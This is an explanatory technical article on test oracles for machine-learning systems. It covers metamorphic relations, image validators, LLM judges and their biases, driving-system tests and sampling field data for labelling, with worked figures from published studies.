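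Sometimes the right answer depends on what the developer wants. For their insect rule, Mozumder and colleagues generated a picture of a moth on a daisy, which an ImageNet classifier can give only one label. They leave it to the developer to decide whether "daisy" is a fault.

These studies provide little evidence about how often experts disagree over the rules. Several members of Mozumder's team judged whether 300 images met the rule's condition and disagreed on only 1.7% of them, but they did not judge whether the rule itself was right. If experts disagree about a rule, a tester could apply it only to the cases on which they agree and have a person review the rest.

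### What the EU AI Act requires

Traffic law describes how to drive, so testers can turn parts of it into rules that a test can check. The EU's AI Act is much less specific about how a system should behave. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics they used. The article sets no minimum score, so providers still have to choose and justify a threshold.

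The EU postponed these requirements in 2026. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), they will apply to stand-alone systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses from December 2, 2027, and to other high-risk systems, mainly ones built into regulated products, from August 2028.

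## How far can the oracle itself be trusted?

An oracle can raise false alarms, and it can pass wrong outputs. Precision is the share of alarms that are real faults, and recall is the share of real faults that raise an alarm:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of real faults the oracle flags, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of real faults it misses. Among 1,000 digits, the ICOS tool would flag about 27 of 35 real errors, along with 7 correct answers. Its precision is 27/34, or 79%, and its recall is 27/35, or 77%.

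Precision depends on the network as well as the oracle. Suppose ICOS still flags 77% of errors and 0.7% of correct answers, but the network's accuracy improves from 96.5% to 99.5%. Only 5 of the 1,000 answers are then wrong. ICOS flags about 4 of them and 7 correct ones, so its precision falls to roughly a third. As the network improves, a larger share of the alarms will be false, even if the oracle doesn't change.

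A tester can estimate precision by having people check a sample of the alarms. Estimating recall also requires checking tests that passed, which takes many labels when faults are rare. This is probably why studies report precision far more often.

### Where false alarms come from

When an oracle compares outputs before and after a change to the input, a false alarm can come from three places:

- The changed input may be invalid. If a tester brightens a digit until the image is almost white, nobody can say which digit it shows, so no answer is right.
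- The correct answer may have changed, as when a few altered pixels turn a 3 into a 5.
- The comparison of outputs may be faulty. "Sofa" and "couch" are the same answer, but a program that compares letters will report a violation. A test that compares image regions has a similar problem if the attribution scores don't reflect what the network used.

*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take an image and a text together, by altering images, questions and captions. It collected 148,314 outputs that no longer matched the stored answer. An automated judge decided that the correct answer had changed in 14.8% of these cases and that the new output was also correct in 1.4%. In another 2.1%, the input was invalid or the judge gave no verdict. That left 81.7% as failures.

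Changed answers were the main cause of false alarms, even though filters had already removed many of the inputs likely to have this problem. Faulty comparisons look rare partly because two of the three tasks had only two possible answers. In the third task, where models answered questions in their own words, faulty comparisons made up 3.2% of the cases.

### What people saw in generated images

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked people to check the output of five test generators, programs that make new inputs on which a network fails. DLFuzz and DeepXplore, which they adapted to test one network at a time, change the pixels of an existing image. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal numbers from which a generative network produces an image. DeepJanus converts a digit into curves, moves their control points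 and redraws the digit.

Each generator produced 100 failures on MNIST digits and 100 on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset). All except DeepJanus, whose curves can't represent complex photographs, also produced 20 on ImageNet. The original label was always "5" for the digits and "pizza" for ImageNet.

Riccio and Tonella then recruited 220 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Two people looked at each image and said what it showed, or that it did not belong to the task. The researchers left out images that one person called valid and the other called invalid. Each cell in the table gives the share of the remaining images that were valid, then the share of valid images that kept their label.

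| Generator | MNIST digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | Not tested |

People could recognise most of the images, but often as something other than a 5. On house numbers, only 38% of valid images kept their label on average, and 9% did for Sinvad and DeepJanus.

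Even 9% overstates how many of the reported failures were real, because it is a share of the valid images only. Sinvad's 100 reported failures on house numbers break down roughly as follows:

| What the two people decided | Images |
|---|---|
| They disagreed about whether the image was valid | 26 |
| It was not a house number | 7 |
| It was a valid house number, but no longer a 5 | 61 |
| It was still a 5, so the network was wrong | 6 |

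People confirmed about 6 of the 100 failures, or 8% of the 74 images they agreed on. Even if all 26 disputed images were real failures, the total would be 32, and an image that people can't agree on is poor evidence against a network. For DeepJanus, the assessors agreed on 76 images, of which 46 were valid and about 4 kept their label.

The network may also have been wrong about some of the 61 images that were no longer a 5. If people saw a 1 and the network answered 7, the network made an error, but not the one Sinvad reported, and the 9% doesn't include it.

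Riccio and Tonella think Sinvad did badly because it lets the generative network's internal numbers go outside the range seen in training. DeepXplore's problem was simpler, as its lighting change sometimes left an image almost completely white or black.

### Automatic validity checks

Checking every image by hand is slow, so researchers have built programs called validators to do it. DAIV and SelfOracle both use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. After training on house numbers, the pair rebuilds new house numbers well and other kinds of image less well. The validator rejects any image that the pair rebuilds too poorly.

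SelfOracle sets its threshold from the training images alone. It measures the rebuilding error $e$ on each of them, fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the results and picks the threshold $\tau$ for which

$$\Pr[e>\tau]=\alpha.$$

The tester chooses $\alpha$, the share of genuine images that the validator may wrongly reject. Riccio and Tonella set it to 0.01%, so SelfOracle rejected an image only if it was harder to reconstruct than about 9,999 in 10,000 training images.

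DAIV, which Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) introduced in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, also needs examples of invalid images. For handwritten digits, Dola and her co-authors used pictures of clothing. DAIV tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the two sets, as measured by the F-measure, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

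The chosen threshold wrongly rejected 0.3% of digits and wrongly accepted 1.4% of clothing images. Both rates are low, but telling a digit from a shirt is much easier than telling a smudged digit from an unreadable one.

Dola and colleagues used DAIV to check tests from three generators and classified an average of 42% as invalid, including every test from the concolic tool, but people might have accepted many of them. In the later study, both assessors recognised a digit in 99 of DLFuzz's MNIST images, but DAIV rejected 59 of these, probably because they had faint noise in the background. Backgrounds in the original dataset are always plain black.

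Dola and colleagues found that invalid tests can inflate neuron coverage. In one example, 100 valid tests from DeepXplore covered 69% of a small network's neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised coverage to 81%.

In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two validators accepted 84% of all the images and agreed with people 78% of the time on average. That sounds fairly good until one considers that people called about 90% of the images valid. A program that accepted everything would have agreed with them more often. Adding up Riccio and Tonella's counts for all the generators and datasets gives this comparison:

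| | DAIV | SelfOracle | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid images wrongly rejected, out of 819 | 216 | 107 | 0 |
| Invalid images correctly rejected, out of 95 | 40 | 29 | 0 |
| Agreement with people | 70% | 81% | 90% |

All 29 of SelfOracle's correct rejections were house-number images from DeepJanus. It rejected 75 of the 76 images in that group, including 46 that people considered valid.

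On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image. People disagreed about half of Sinvad's 20 images and said that 4 of the other 10 showed no real object. Riccio and Tonella describe one as an incoherent patchwork. ImageNet's photographs contain such varied edges, colours and textures that an autoencoder trained on them can rebuild almost any picture piece by piece, even if the pieces don't form an object. DAIV also had no threshold that separated valid from invalid images well, because its invalid examples were photographs of celebrities, which share many of these features.

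Neither validator checks whether an image has kept its label. If Sinvad turns a 5 into a convincing 1, the autoencoder still reconstructs the image accurately. All 100 house-number images that Sinvad generated passed both validators.

Newer validators learn from people's judgements. In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on Riccio and Tonella's images and the assessors' verdicts. It was up to 14% more accurate than the strongest of six other validators, which included multimodal language models. It also worked on images from generators absent from its training data. But it predicts only validity, so the tester still has to check labels some other way.

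*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) combines several measures of how far an image has changed with active learning, in which the program picks the images for a person to label next. This combination raised average accuracy by at least 12.9% over earlier methods.

### Better generators help with some images

Image generators have also improved. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared two older kinds of generator with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture that fits a written description. They used smaller and larger changes to search for pictures that a classifier got wrong, and had 364 people check the results. The table shows how many of the diffusion model's reported failures were valid images with the intended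 label.

| Images | Smaller changes | Larger changes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 6 of 44 (14%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| House numbers | 15 of 66 (23%) | 4 of 95 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 29 of 78 (37%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 39 of 86 (45%) | 46 of 87 (53%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 65 of 71 (92%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |

These percentages count an image as unconfirmed if the two assessors disagreed, so they are somewhat pessimistic. Even so, the same generator and search method gave a precision of 86% on pizza and 4% on house numbers. A tester can't measure precision on one kind of image and assume it holds for another.

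An older kind of generator was sometimes a better choice than the newest kind, the diffusion model. On MNIST, a generative adversarial network produced 42 confirmed failures out of 96, with larger changes. Maryam and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model did poorly on greyscale digits because it was originally trained on colour pictures. That model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, is now several generations old, and current models may well do better.

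### A language model as the judge

Testers increasingly use a language model to do the checking. It can recognise that "sofa" and "couch" mean the same thing, or that a paraphrase has changed the meaning of a question. It can also grade an essay or a summary, where a stored answer would be of little use.

Duan and colleagues used a vision-language model, Llama 4 Maverick, as the judge in VLTest. They first gave it the seed with its correct answer and the changed input, and asked whether that answer still applied. This prompt left out the tested model's output, so the output could not affect the decision. In a separate call, the judge decided whether the output was wrong. VLTest counted a failure only if the judge found both that the old answer still applied and that the output was wrong.

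Nine graduate students then checked samples of the judge's decisions. Of the failures it had confirmed, they judged about 92% to be real for image-caption matching, 89% for statements about pairs of images, and 94% for open questions. They also agreed with 85% to 95% of the rejections they checked. Based on these figures, roughly 77% of the original 148,314 output changes were probably real failures, so counting every change as a failure would have overstated the total by about 30%.

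The judge contradicted itself in 2.8% of the cases where Duan and colleagues had changed both image and text. It classed the old answer as still applicable to a control input, then marked that same answer wrong.

Changing the image and the text together can alter the correct answer even when neither change does so alone. The judge decided that this had happened in 8.3% of the cases with two changes. For example, an edit might make a blue tennis court slightly greener while a paraphrase turns "blue" into "deep blue". Each change might be acceptable alone, but together they could make the caption false. A tester therefore has to check the combined input too.

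Language models also have known biases as judges. They tend to favour answers that are longer, use Markdown formatting (such as bullet points) or come from their own family of models. Kim and colleagues found that they can also accept mistakes they would have made themselves.

The formatting bias varies a lot between models. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) showed three judges the same correct answer twice, once plain and once with a bullet point in front, and asked which was more faithful to the source. With answers of one or two words, GLM-5.2 chose the bulleted version about 90% of the time, while Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never did. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose it 24% of the time for short English answers and 43% for short Turkish ones, but 81% for Turkish answers of 16 words or more. Ballı always showed the two versions in the same order, so some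 of this may be a preference for position rather than format.

### Testing the judge

The bullet-point comparison is a metamorphic test with the judge as the system under test. Such tests can be hard to write because the right relation depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. Adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage. Bullet points shouldn't affect a score for accuracy, but they might reasonably affect one for professionalism.

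*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) automates this step with a tool of the same name. The tool gives a language model the judge's instructions, its code and some typical inputs. The model lists the abilities this judge needs, then works out how to test each one using six general requirements, such as that scores should move in the right direction and stay stable under irrelevant changes. Each resulting test specifies a change to make to a text and the expected effect on the score.

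One recipe for a toxicity judge adds an insult without swear words. The original text describes a neighbourhood energy programme. The new version adds that the local association works at about the level of a daycare room and should receive its documents in very large print, with pictures. If $s$ is the toxicity score and $\varepsilon$ a small allowance for random variation, the judge passes when

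$$s_{\text{changed}}\ge s_{\text{original}}-\varepsilon.$$

A generated test can go wrong at three points, and SANE checks each of them. The recipe has to suit the judge ($A$), the new text has to carry out the recipe ($Z$), and the expected effect has to apply to that particular text ($I$). The probability that a test is valid is

$$\Pr(A)\,\Pr(Z\mid A)\,\Pr(I\mid A,Z)=0.812\times0.708\times0.987\approx0.57.$$

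About 43% of the potential tests were unusable, usually because the recipe didn't suit the judge or the new text didn't follow the recipe.

Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with the Judge Reliability Harness (JRH), which applies a fixed list of human-written recipes. Claude Opus 5 generated the tests for both tools. The tests covered judges of faithfulness to a source, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity.

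| | SANE | JRH |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes tried, counting each judge separately | 133 | 35 |
| Recipes that suited the judge | 108 | 25 |
| Recipes for which most sampled tests were valid | 77 | 21 |
| Of these, recipes that exposed a fault | 31 | 10 |

JRH's 25 suitable pairings came from only seven different recipes. Similar shares of recipes reached the third row (58% for SANE and 60% for JRH), so SANE's advantage came from trying more recipes. SANE found faults in all five judges, while JRH found none in the judges of professionalism or toxicity.

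Some of those faults may not be real. A recipe counted as exposing a fault if a single valid test broke the expected relation, and each judge scored each text only once. GPT-5.2 checked the tests' validity by majority vote over three runs. Runs of the same model probably share many mistakes, and nobody checked a sample of the verdicts by hand. Ludwick and Hsiao acknowledge that human review would give an independent estimate of the error.

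Their comparison with human labels is better evidence. They ranked 11 models as judges of faithfulness, first by how many of SANE's tests each model passed and then by how well its scores separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in FaithBench, a human-labelled collection. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 means identical order. For JRH the correlation was 0.10, no better than chance. SANE's tests therefore seem to measure something that matters for judging faithfulness, although 11 models is a small sample and the other four qualities had no such check.

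### A 32-point effect that did not exist

Ballı describes how a faulty set of test items can make a judge look biased. Each item paired a true answer with a false one, and the judge had to pick the true one. DeepSeek wrote the Turkish answers, while the English ones came from an existing collection. GLM-5.2 picked the true answer 96% of the time in English but 64% in Turkish.

The 32-point gap held up under four kinds of checking. It appeared with 50 items and again with 500, and the larger sample narrowed the margin of error. Ballı also found a plausible explanation, that GLM had seen little Turkish in training. In a controlled experiment, GLM's accuracy rose from 61% to 100% when Turkish items written by Gemini replaced DeepSeek's, which seemed to show that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's writing in particular.

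Then Ballı read the items. DeepSeek's false answers averaged two words, and none was a proper false answer. 81% were the cut-off beginning of a conversational phrase such as "Of course", 12% repeated the true answer exactly, and the rest were other fragments. The program limited replies to five tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). This was enough for a judge to answer "A" or "B", but the limit also applied when DeepSeek was writing the answers. Gemini's answers came through a different part of the code with no such limit.

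After Ballı corrected the setting, 98.8% of DeepSeek's false answers were valid and GLM picked the true answer every time in a test of 80 items. The earlier checks had all compared the judges' scores, which were accurate for the items the judges had received.

Ballı argues that such faults are easier to find when a program generates the false answers by a fixed rule. To demonstrate this, Ballı had a program change the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences, but deliberately made it skip 20. Comparing each new sentence with its original identified all 20 immediately, at no cost. This fault is very easy to detect, and the comparison would miss a changed number that left the sentence true. Even this simple check isn't possible when a language model writes the false answer freely, so somebody has to read a sample.

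### Reviewing a sample

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each source before calculating anything. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item requires reading 13 items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. Reading 20 items will therefore catch a broken program but may miss faults that affect only an occasional item.

Estimating an oracle's precision takes a larger sample. When Duan's reviewers confirmed 37 of 40 alarms, the estimate was 92.5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 80% to 98%. Estimating precision to within about five points would take around 140 alarms. The tester should also sample each type of change separately, since fog and rotation may have quite different false-alarm rates. Including some tests that passed gives a rough idea of what the oracle misses.

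How often human reviewers agree with a language-model judge also depends on how they review its decisions. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), one person accepted 718 of the judge's 719 decisions. Checking whether a verdict is acceptable may produce more agreement than labelling the same cases from scratch. Duan's reviewers did not see the judge's verdict. Two of them labelled each case independently, and a third settled disagreements.

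Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other, as with the validators that did worse than accepting everything. Scott's $\pi$ corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $P_o$ with $P_e$, the agreement expected by chance:

$$\pi=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

This measure uses the same scale as kappa, where 0 means chance. On the combined counts from Riccio and Tonella's study, SelfOracle scores 0.14, DAIV scores 0.04, and accepting everything scores slightly below 0. Krippendorff's alpha, which Duan and colleagues used, works on the same principle. Their reviewers' agreement was 0.82 on whether the correct answer had changed and 0.88 on whether the output was wrong, so people could apply both rules fairly consistently.

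Judges of more complex work can do much worse. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), which tests models that produce several kinds of media, reports a $\pi$ of 0.41 between its language-model judge and people. Both marked between 50% and 60% of outputs as correct, so they would have agreed about half the time by chance. A $\pi$ of 0.41 therefore means they agreed on about 70% of outputs.

### Choosing the threshold

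Most oracles have a threshold, and adjusting it to catch more faults usually raises more false alarms. Suppose a strict setting raises 200 alarms, of which 160 are real, and a looser one raises 600, of which 240 are real. Precision falls from 80% to 40%, but it is more useful to compare the extra work with the extra faults found. The looser setting adds 400 alarms and 80 real faults, so a reviewer reads five alarms for each additional fault. That is probably worthwhile for a network that steers a car, but it may not be for one that sorts holiday photographs.

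A tester who tries many thresholds and reports only the best result has the same problem as a developer who picks the best of fifty networks on one test set. Reporting results at several thresholds helps. Ludwick and Hsiao varied the number of valid tests a recipe needed from five out of ten to all ten, and SANE stayed ahead of JRH at every setting. Duan and colleagues instead set their thresholds on a pilot with 20 seeds for each task, then left those seeds out of the results.

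## Do these oracles find faults that labelled tests miss?

An oracle that rarely raises false alarms is still not worth running if ordinary labelled tests find the same faults. To check this, researchers have to run both on the same inputs and count where the results differ. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) did this with about 560,000 tests in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*.

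### Relations against labels

Cho and his co-authors searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks and built 36 of them into a tool called LLMORPH. They used it to test Llama 3.1 70B, Hermes 2 and a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scoring how positive a film review is, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. For each task, they applied the relations to 1,000 labelled examples.

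Most of the relations require the answer to stay the same after a harmless change, such as a paraphrase or a typing error, while others require it to change after an edit such as adding a negation.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o. The passage said only that glaciers form in an area called a cirque, and the question asked which features glaciers form. GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown", but answered "cirque" after the tool added some spaces to the text. It would have passed a labelled test on the original question, so only the relation, which requires the two answers to match, reveals this fault.

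In the main experiment, the researchers checked each seed's answer against its label and each pair of answers against the relation. The table shows the percentage of tests with each result. The percentages add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

| | Relation holds | Relation broken |
|---|---|---|
| Seed's answer matches the label | 53% | 11% |
| Seed's answer does not match | 27% | 10% |

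About half of all violations (11 out of 21) came from seeds that the model had answered correctly. But the relations held in 73% of tests with a wrong seed answer (27 of every 37), so they missed those errors. Cho and colleagues suggest that a model that gets the seed wrong often makes a similar mistake on the follow-up.

The results for each task show something else. These percentages are calculated from rounded figures, so differences of a point or two mean little.

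| Task | Seed answers that did not match the label | Violations when the seed answer matched | Violations when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 24% | 12% | 13% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 29% | 18% | 21% |
| Film reviews | 18% | 27% | 28% |
| Relations between people or things | 87% | 31% | 34% |

Within each task, violations were almost as common when the original answer was right as when it was wrong. A violation is therefore very weak evidence of whether the model answered the original question correctly.

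The 87% in the last row is probably much too high. Several answers can be right in this task, but the researchers kept only one as the label, so labelled tests can also raise false alarms by marking correct answers wrong. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

### How many of the extra faults are real?

Three of the researchers reviewed a sample of the violations and judged 62% to be real faults. The paper gives the sample size as 967 in some places and 937 in others. If 62% of the violations with a correct seed answer are also real faults, then in about 7% of all tests the relations found a real fault that the seed's label missed.

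That assumption may be wrong. At a rate of 38%, false alarms would make up about 8% of all tests. The 11% would fall to 3% if they all came from seeds with correct answers, and would not change if none did. The 62% is also uncertain as an overall figure, because the researchers sampled three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that was rarely broken counted as much as one with thousands of violations.

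A tester could use labels to catch even some of the real faults in this group. The labelled test checked only the answer for the seed. When the answer should stay the same, a tester who has the seed's label can copy it to the follow-up, as with the foggy photographs. The changed inputs reveal the extra faults, and the relation lets a tester use those inputs without labels.

The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. For example, one program misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task, so a tester could drop the worst combinations.

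Repeating the tests doesn't separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed tests nine times, and 28% failed all ten times. Among the violations people had reviewed, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed every time.

Terragni recommends using the relations to watch for changes. A team can run the same tests whenever it changes the model or its instructions, and investigate if the failure rate rises. This works despite the false alarms, as long as their rate stays about the same.

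### Do the results apply to newer models?

The three models are several generations old, so the 7% is not an estimate for current models. GPT-4 violated the relations least often, in 14% of tests, compared with 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes. About two-thirds of GPT-4's violations came from correctly answered seeds, compared with 57% for Hermes. That share will tend to rise as models improve, because fewer seed answers will be wrong.

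More recent work has tested newer methods, but on small models. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tested models with 66 million to 500 million parameters that had scored between 83% and 96% on held-out data. They used attribution to find the words that most influenced an answer. A language model then removed or weakened one of those words, or inserted a misleading one. Automatic checks rejected the new text if it and the original did not imply each other, or if it read much less naturally than the original.

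This produced 2.3 times as many failures that passed the checks as simpler changes did. But the comparison is with other ways of changing the text, not with labelled tests. Some of the changes are also doubtful. One example turns "a fresh perspective" into "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and a model that then calls the review negative may well be right. Neither experiment shows how often relations would find extra faults in today's largest models.

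### From single images to driving

A fault matters more if it leads to failure in use. When a network steers a car, each steering output affects the next images from the camera, and a test on separate images misses this effect.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared offline and online tests of three steering networks from a public competition. They created 90 scenarios in a driving simulator, with different roads, traffic and weather. In the offline test, each network saw a fixed series of images and passed if its average steering error was less than 2.5 degrees. In the online test, the network steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of the lane.

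The researchers chose 2.5 degrees to match the one-metre limit. At 30 km/h, a car travels 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, a cautious figure for a driver's reaction time. If it heads 2.5 degrees off course for that long, it drifts by

$$22.5\times\sin 2.5^\circ\approx 0.98\ \text{metres}.$$

The two tests gave different results in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda:

| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
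|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 13 | 18 | 13 |
| Passed offline, failed when driving | 40 | 57 | 53 |
| Failed offline, passed when driving | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed both tests | 36 | 15 | 23 |

Altogether, the networks passed the offline test 194 times, and in 150 of those cases (77%) they failed when driving. They failed the offline test 76 times, and in 74 of those cases (97%) they also failed when driving. The networks failed 83% of all drives, so a failed offline test raised the chance of a driving failure by only 14 percentage points. The offline tests caught only a third of the driving failures.

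Ul Haq and his co-authors attribute the difference to small errors that add up. In one scenario, the steering angle was never wrong by more than one degree, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. By the same calculation as before, a steady error of one degree moves the car a metre off course in about seven seconds.

They also looked for conditions, such as straight roads or rain, in which a tester could rely on the offline result. No rule for predicting that the two tests would agree was more than 71% accurate.

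Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated an earlier version of this study and reached a different conclusion. They object that an average over a whole drive can hide large errors just before the car leaves its lane, and that the "correct" steering angles came from an autopilot that followed its own path, so its images differed from the network's. They therefore looked only at the images just before each failure and took the correct angle for each image from the most similar labelled image.

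With these changes, the offline errors and the driving failures mostly agreed, both in a simulator and on a small physical car. This agreement is good evidence that errors on single images build up before a failure. It is less useful for predicting failures, because a tester has to run the drive first to know which images to examine.

### From the simulator to the road

A simulator can also give misleading results. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, tested three steering networks on a one-sixteenth scale car and in a simulated copy of its track. They altered the camera images with blur, noise, fog and other effects while the car drove. In 58% of the 285 test conditions, the result was equally serious in both places. It was worse on the real track in 27% of conditions and in the simulator in 15%.

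Adversarial changes to the images gave the opposite pattern. Results were worse in the simulator in 16 of 36 conditions and worse on the real track in none. Stocco and his co-authors think that noise in real images makes these attacks less effective. Simulator tests may therefore overstate the danger from adversarial attacks and understate the danger from blur or noise. The car drove alone on a single 11-metre track, so the percentages may not hold for full-sized cars in traffic.

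The network's uncertainty was useful for choosing which tests to repeat on the real track. The simulated car had no trouble in 86 conditions, but 25 of them caused failures on the real track. Repeating only the 42 conditions with the highest uncertainty would have caught 21 of those 25 failures, without any labels.

### Rules that predict driving better than labels

Newer driving systems plan a path several seconds ahead. The traditional offline test uses the path a human driver took as the label and measures how far the planned path is from it. But *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a different path may be just as good.

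Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared this measure with a score based on rules about driving:

$$\text{score}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+2\,C+5\,EP}{12}.$$

Here $NC$ measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and $DAC$ measures whether it stays on the drivable part of the road. The other terms measure whether it keeps a safe time gap ($TTC$), how comfortable the ride is ($C$) and how much progress it makes ($EP$). The first two terms multiply the rest, so a crash reduces the path's score to zero.

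Wang and his co-authors collected published results and checked how well each measure predicted how systems ranked when driving in a simulator. Distance from the human path had a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven systems, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. The rule-based score had a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems, where 1 would be perfect.

This is encouraging evidence that testers can learn more from knowledge of driving than from labels. But the samples are tiny, the two sets of systems are different, and the driving was simulated. The rules can also reward too much caution. A system called SafeDrive did best on the safety terms but came fifth in the simulator, which penalises cars for driving too slowly.

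### Choosing which field data to label

When labels are scarce, developers can also use operational testing, in which they collect unlabelled inputs from the place where they will use the network, have people label a small sample, and estimate the network's accuracy there. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that wants to check a foreign company's network on its own patients. Each label may require a biopsy, so the hospital needs a good estimate from few labels.

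The simplest method is to label a random sample. Li and his co-authors improve on it with conditioning, which means making the sample match the full set of inputs on something that affects accuracy. Let $H$ be 1 if the network is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $Z$ be that other factor. The variance of $H$ then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(H)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(H\mid Z)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[H\mid Z]\big).$$

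The first part is variation among inputs with the same $Z$, and the second is variation between different values of $Z$. A sample with the right mix of $Z$ values removes the second part from the estimate's error.

Suppose 80% of a hospital's scans come from an old scanner and 20% from a new one. The network is right on 99% of scans from the old scanner but only 30% from the new one, so its overall accuracy is 85.2%. If the hospital labels 100 random scans to estimate that accuracy, the standard error is about 3.6 points, partly because the sample may include too many or too few scans from the new scanner. If it labels 80 scans from the old scanner and 20 from the new one, the standard error falls to 2.2 points. A random sample would need about 250 labels to do as well.

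The tester may not know which factor matters, and an obvious choice, the network's confidence, can fail badly. Li and his co-authors trained digit networks on data with two labels swapped, such as 8 and 0. The networks were confident about wrong answers, so sampling by confidence needed about three to four times as many labels as random sampling.

They therefore used the last hidden layer, the neurons whose outputs the network combines to produce its answer. Their method works as follows:

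1. Run the network on all the unlabelled inputs and divide each neuron's range of outputs into 20 sections.
2. Choose 30 inputs at random.
3. Draw 300 random groups of five more inputs, and add the group that brings the sample closest to the full set.
4. Repeat the third step until the sample is as large as the budget allows, then label it and calculate the accuracy.

To measure closeness, they use the average cross-entropy over the $m$ neurons,

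$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{20}P_S^{\,i}(j)\log P_T^{\,i}(j),$$

where $P_S^{\,i}(j)$ is the share of all inputs for which neuron $i$'s output falls in section $j$, and $P_T^{\,i}(j)$ is the same share in the sample. A lower value means a better match.

In 20 experiments with digits, photographs and steering, this method needed 38% to 71% as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision, and usually about half. It also worked when the inputs differed from the training data, as with darker road images. The reduction was smallest, about 30%, for a digit network that was 98.7% accurate.

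### A failure found or a failure rate estimated

A confirmed violation in metamorphic testing proves that the model can fail on a particular kind of input. Violation rates don't show how often the model fails in use, which operational testing estimates. In Cho's experiment, the rates ranged from 0% to 80%, depending on the metamorphic relation.

An operational test estimates how often the network is wrong in one place over one period, but a random sample of 180 inputs would almost certainly miss a failure as rare as the overturned lorry. Li and colleagues argue that individual failures matter less for neural networks than for ordinary programs, because developers expect a network to make some mistakes. Their argument is reasonable for a network that processes film reviews, but not for one that could drive a car into a construction zone.

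An operational estimate for a steering network also measures errors on single images, so even a precise one may not predict whether the car stays in its lane.

Some methods use the same labels to look for failures and to estimate the failure rate. Guerriero and colleagues note that when a network is accurate, most of the labels in a random sample go to inputs it already gets right. DeepEST, introduced in *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021), selects more of the inputs that look likely to fail, then corrects for this when estimating accuracy. *DeepSample* (2024) adds five more sampling methods with the same aims.

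Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 inputs look suspicious. A tester labels 100 of these and finds 30 errors, then labels 100 of the other 9,000 and finds one. The error rate among the labelled inputs is 15.5%, but the suspicious ones make up only a tenth of the total, so the estimate for all 10,000 is

$$0.1\times 30\%+0.9\times 1\%=3.9\%.$$

A random sample of 200 would have found only about eight errors instead of 31.

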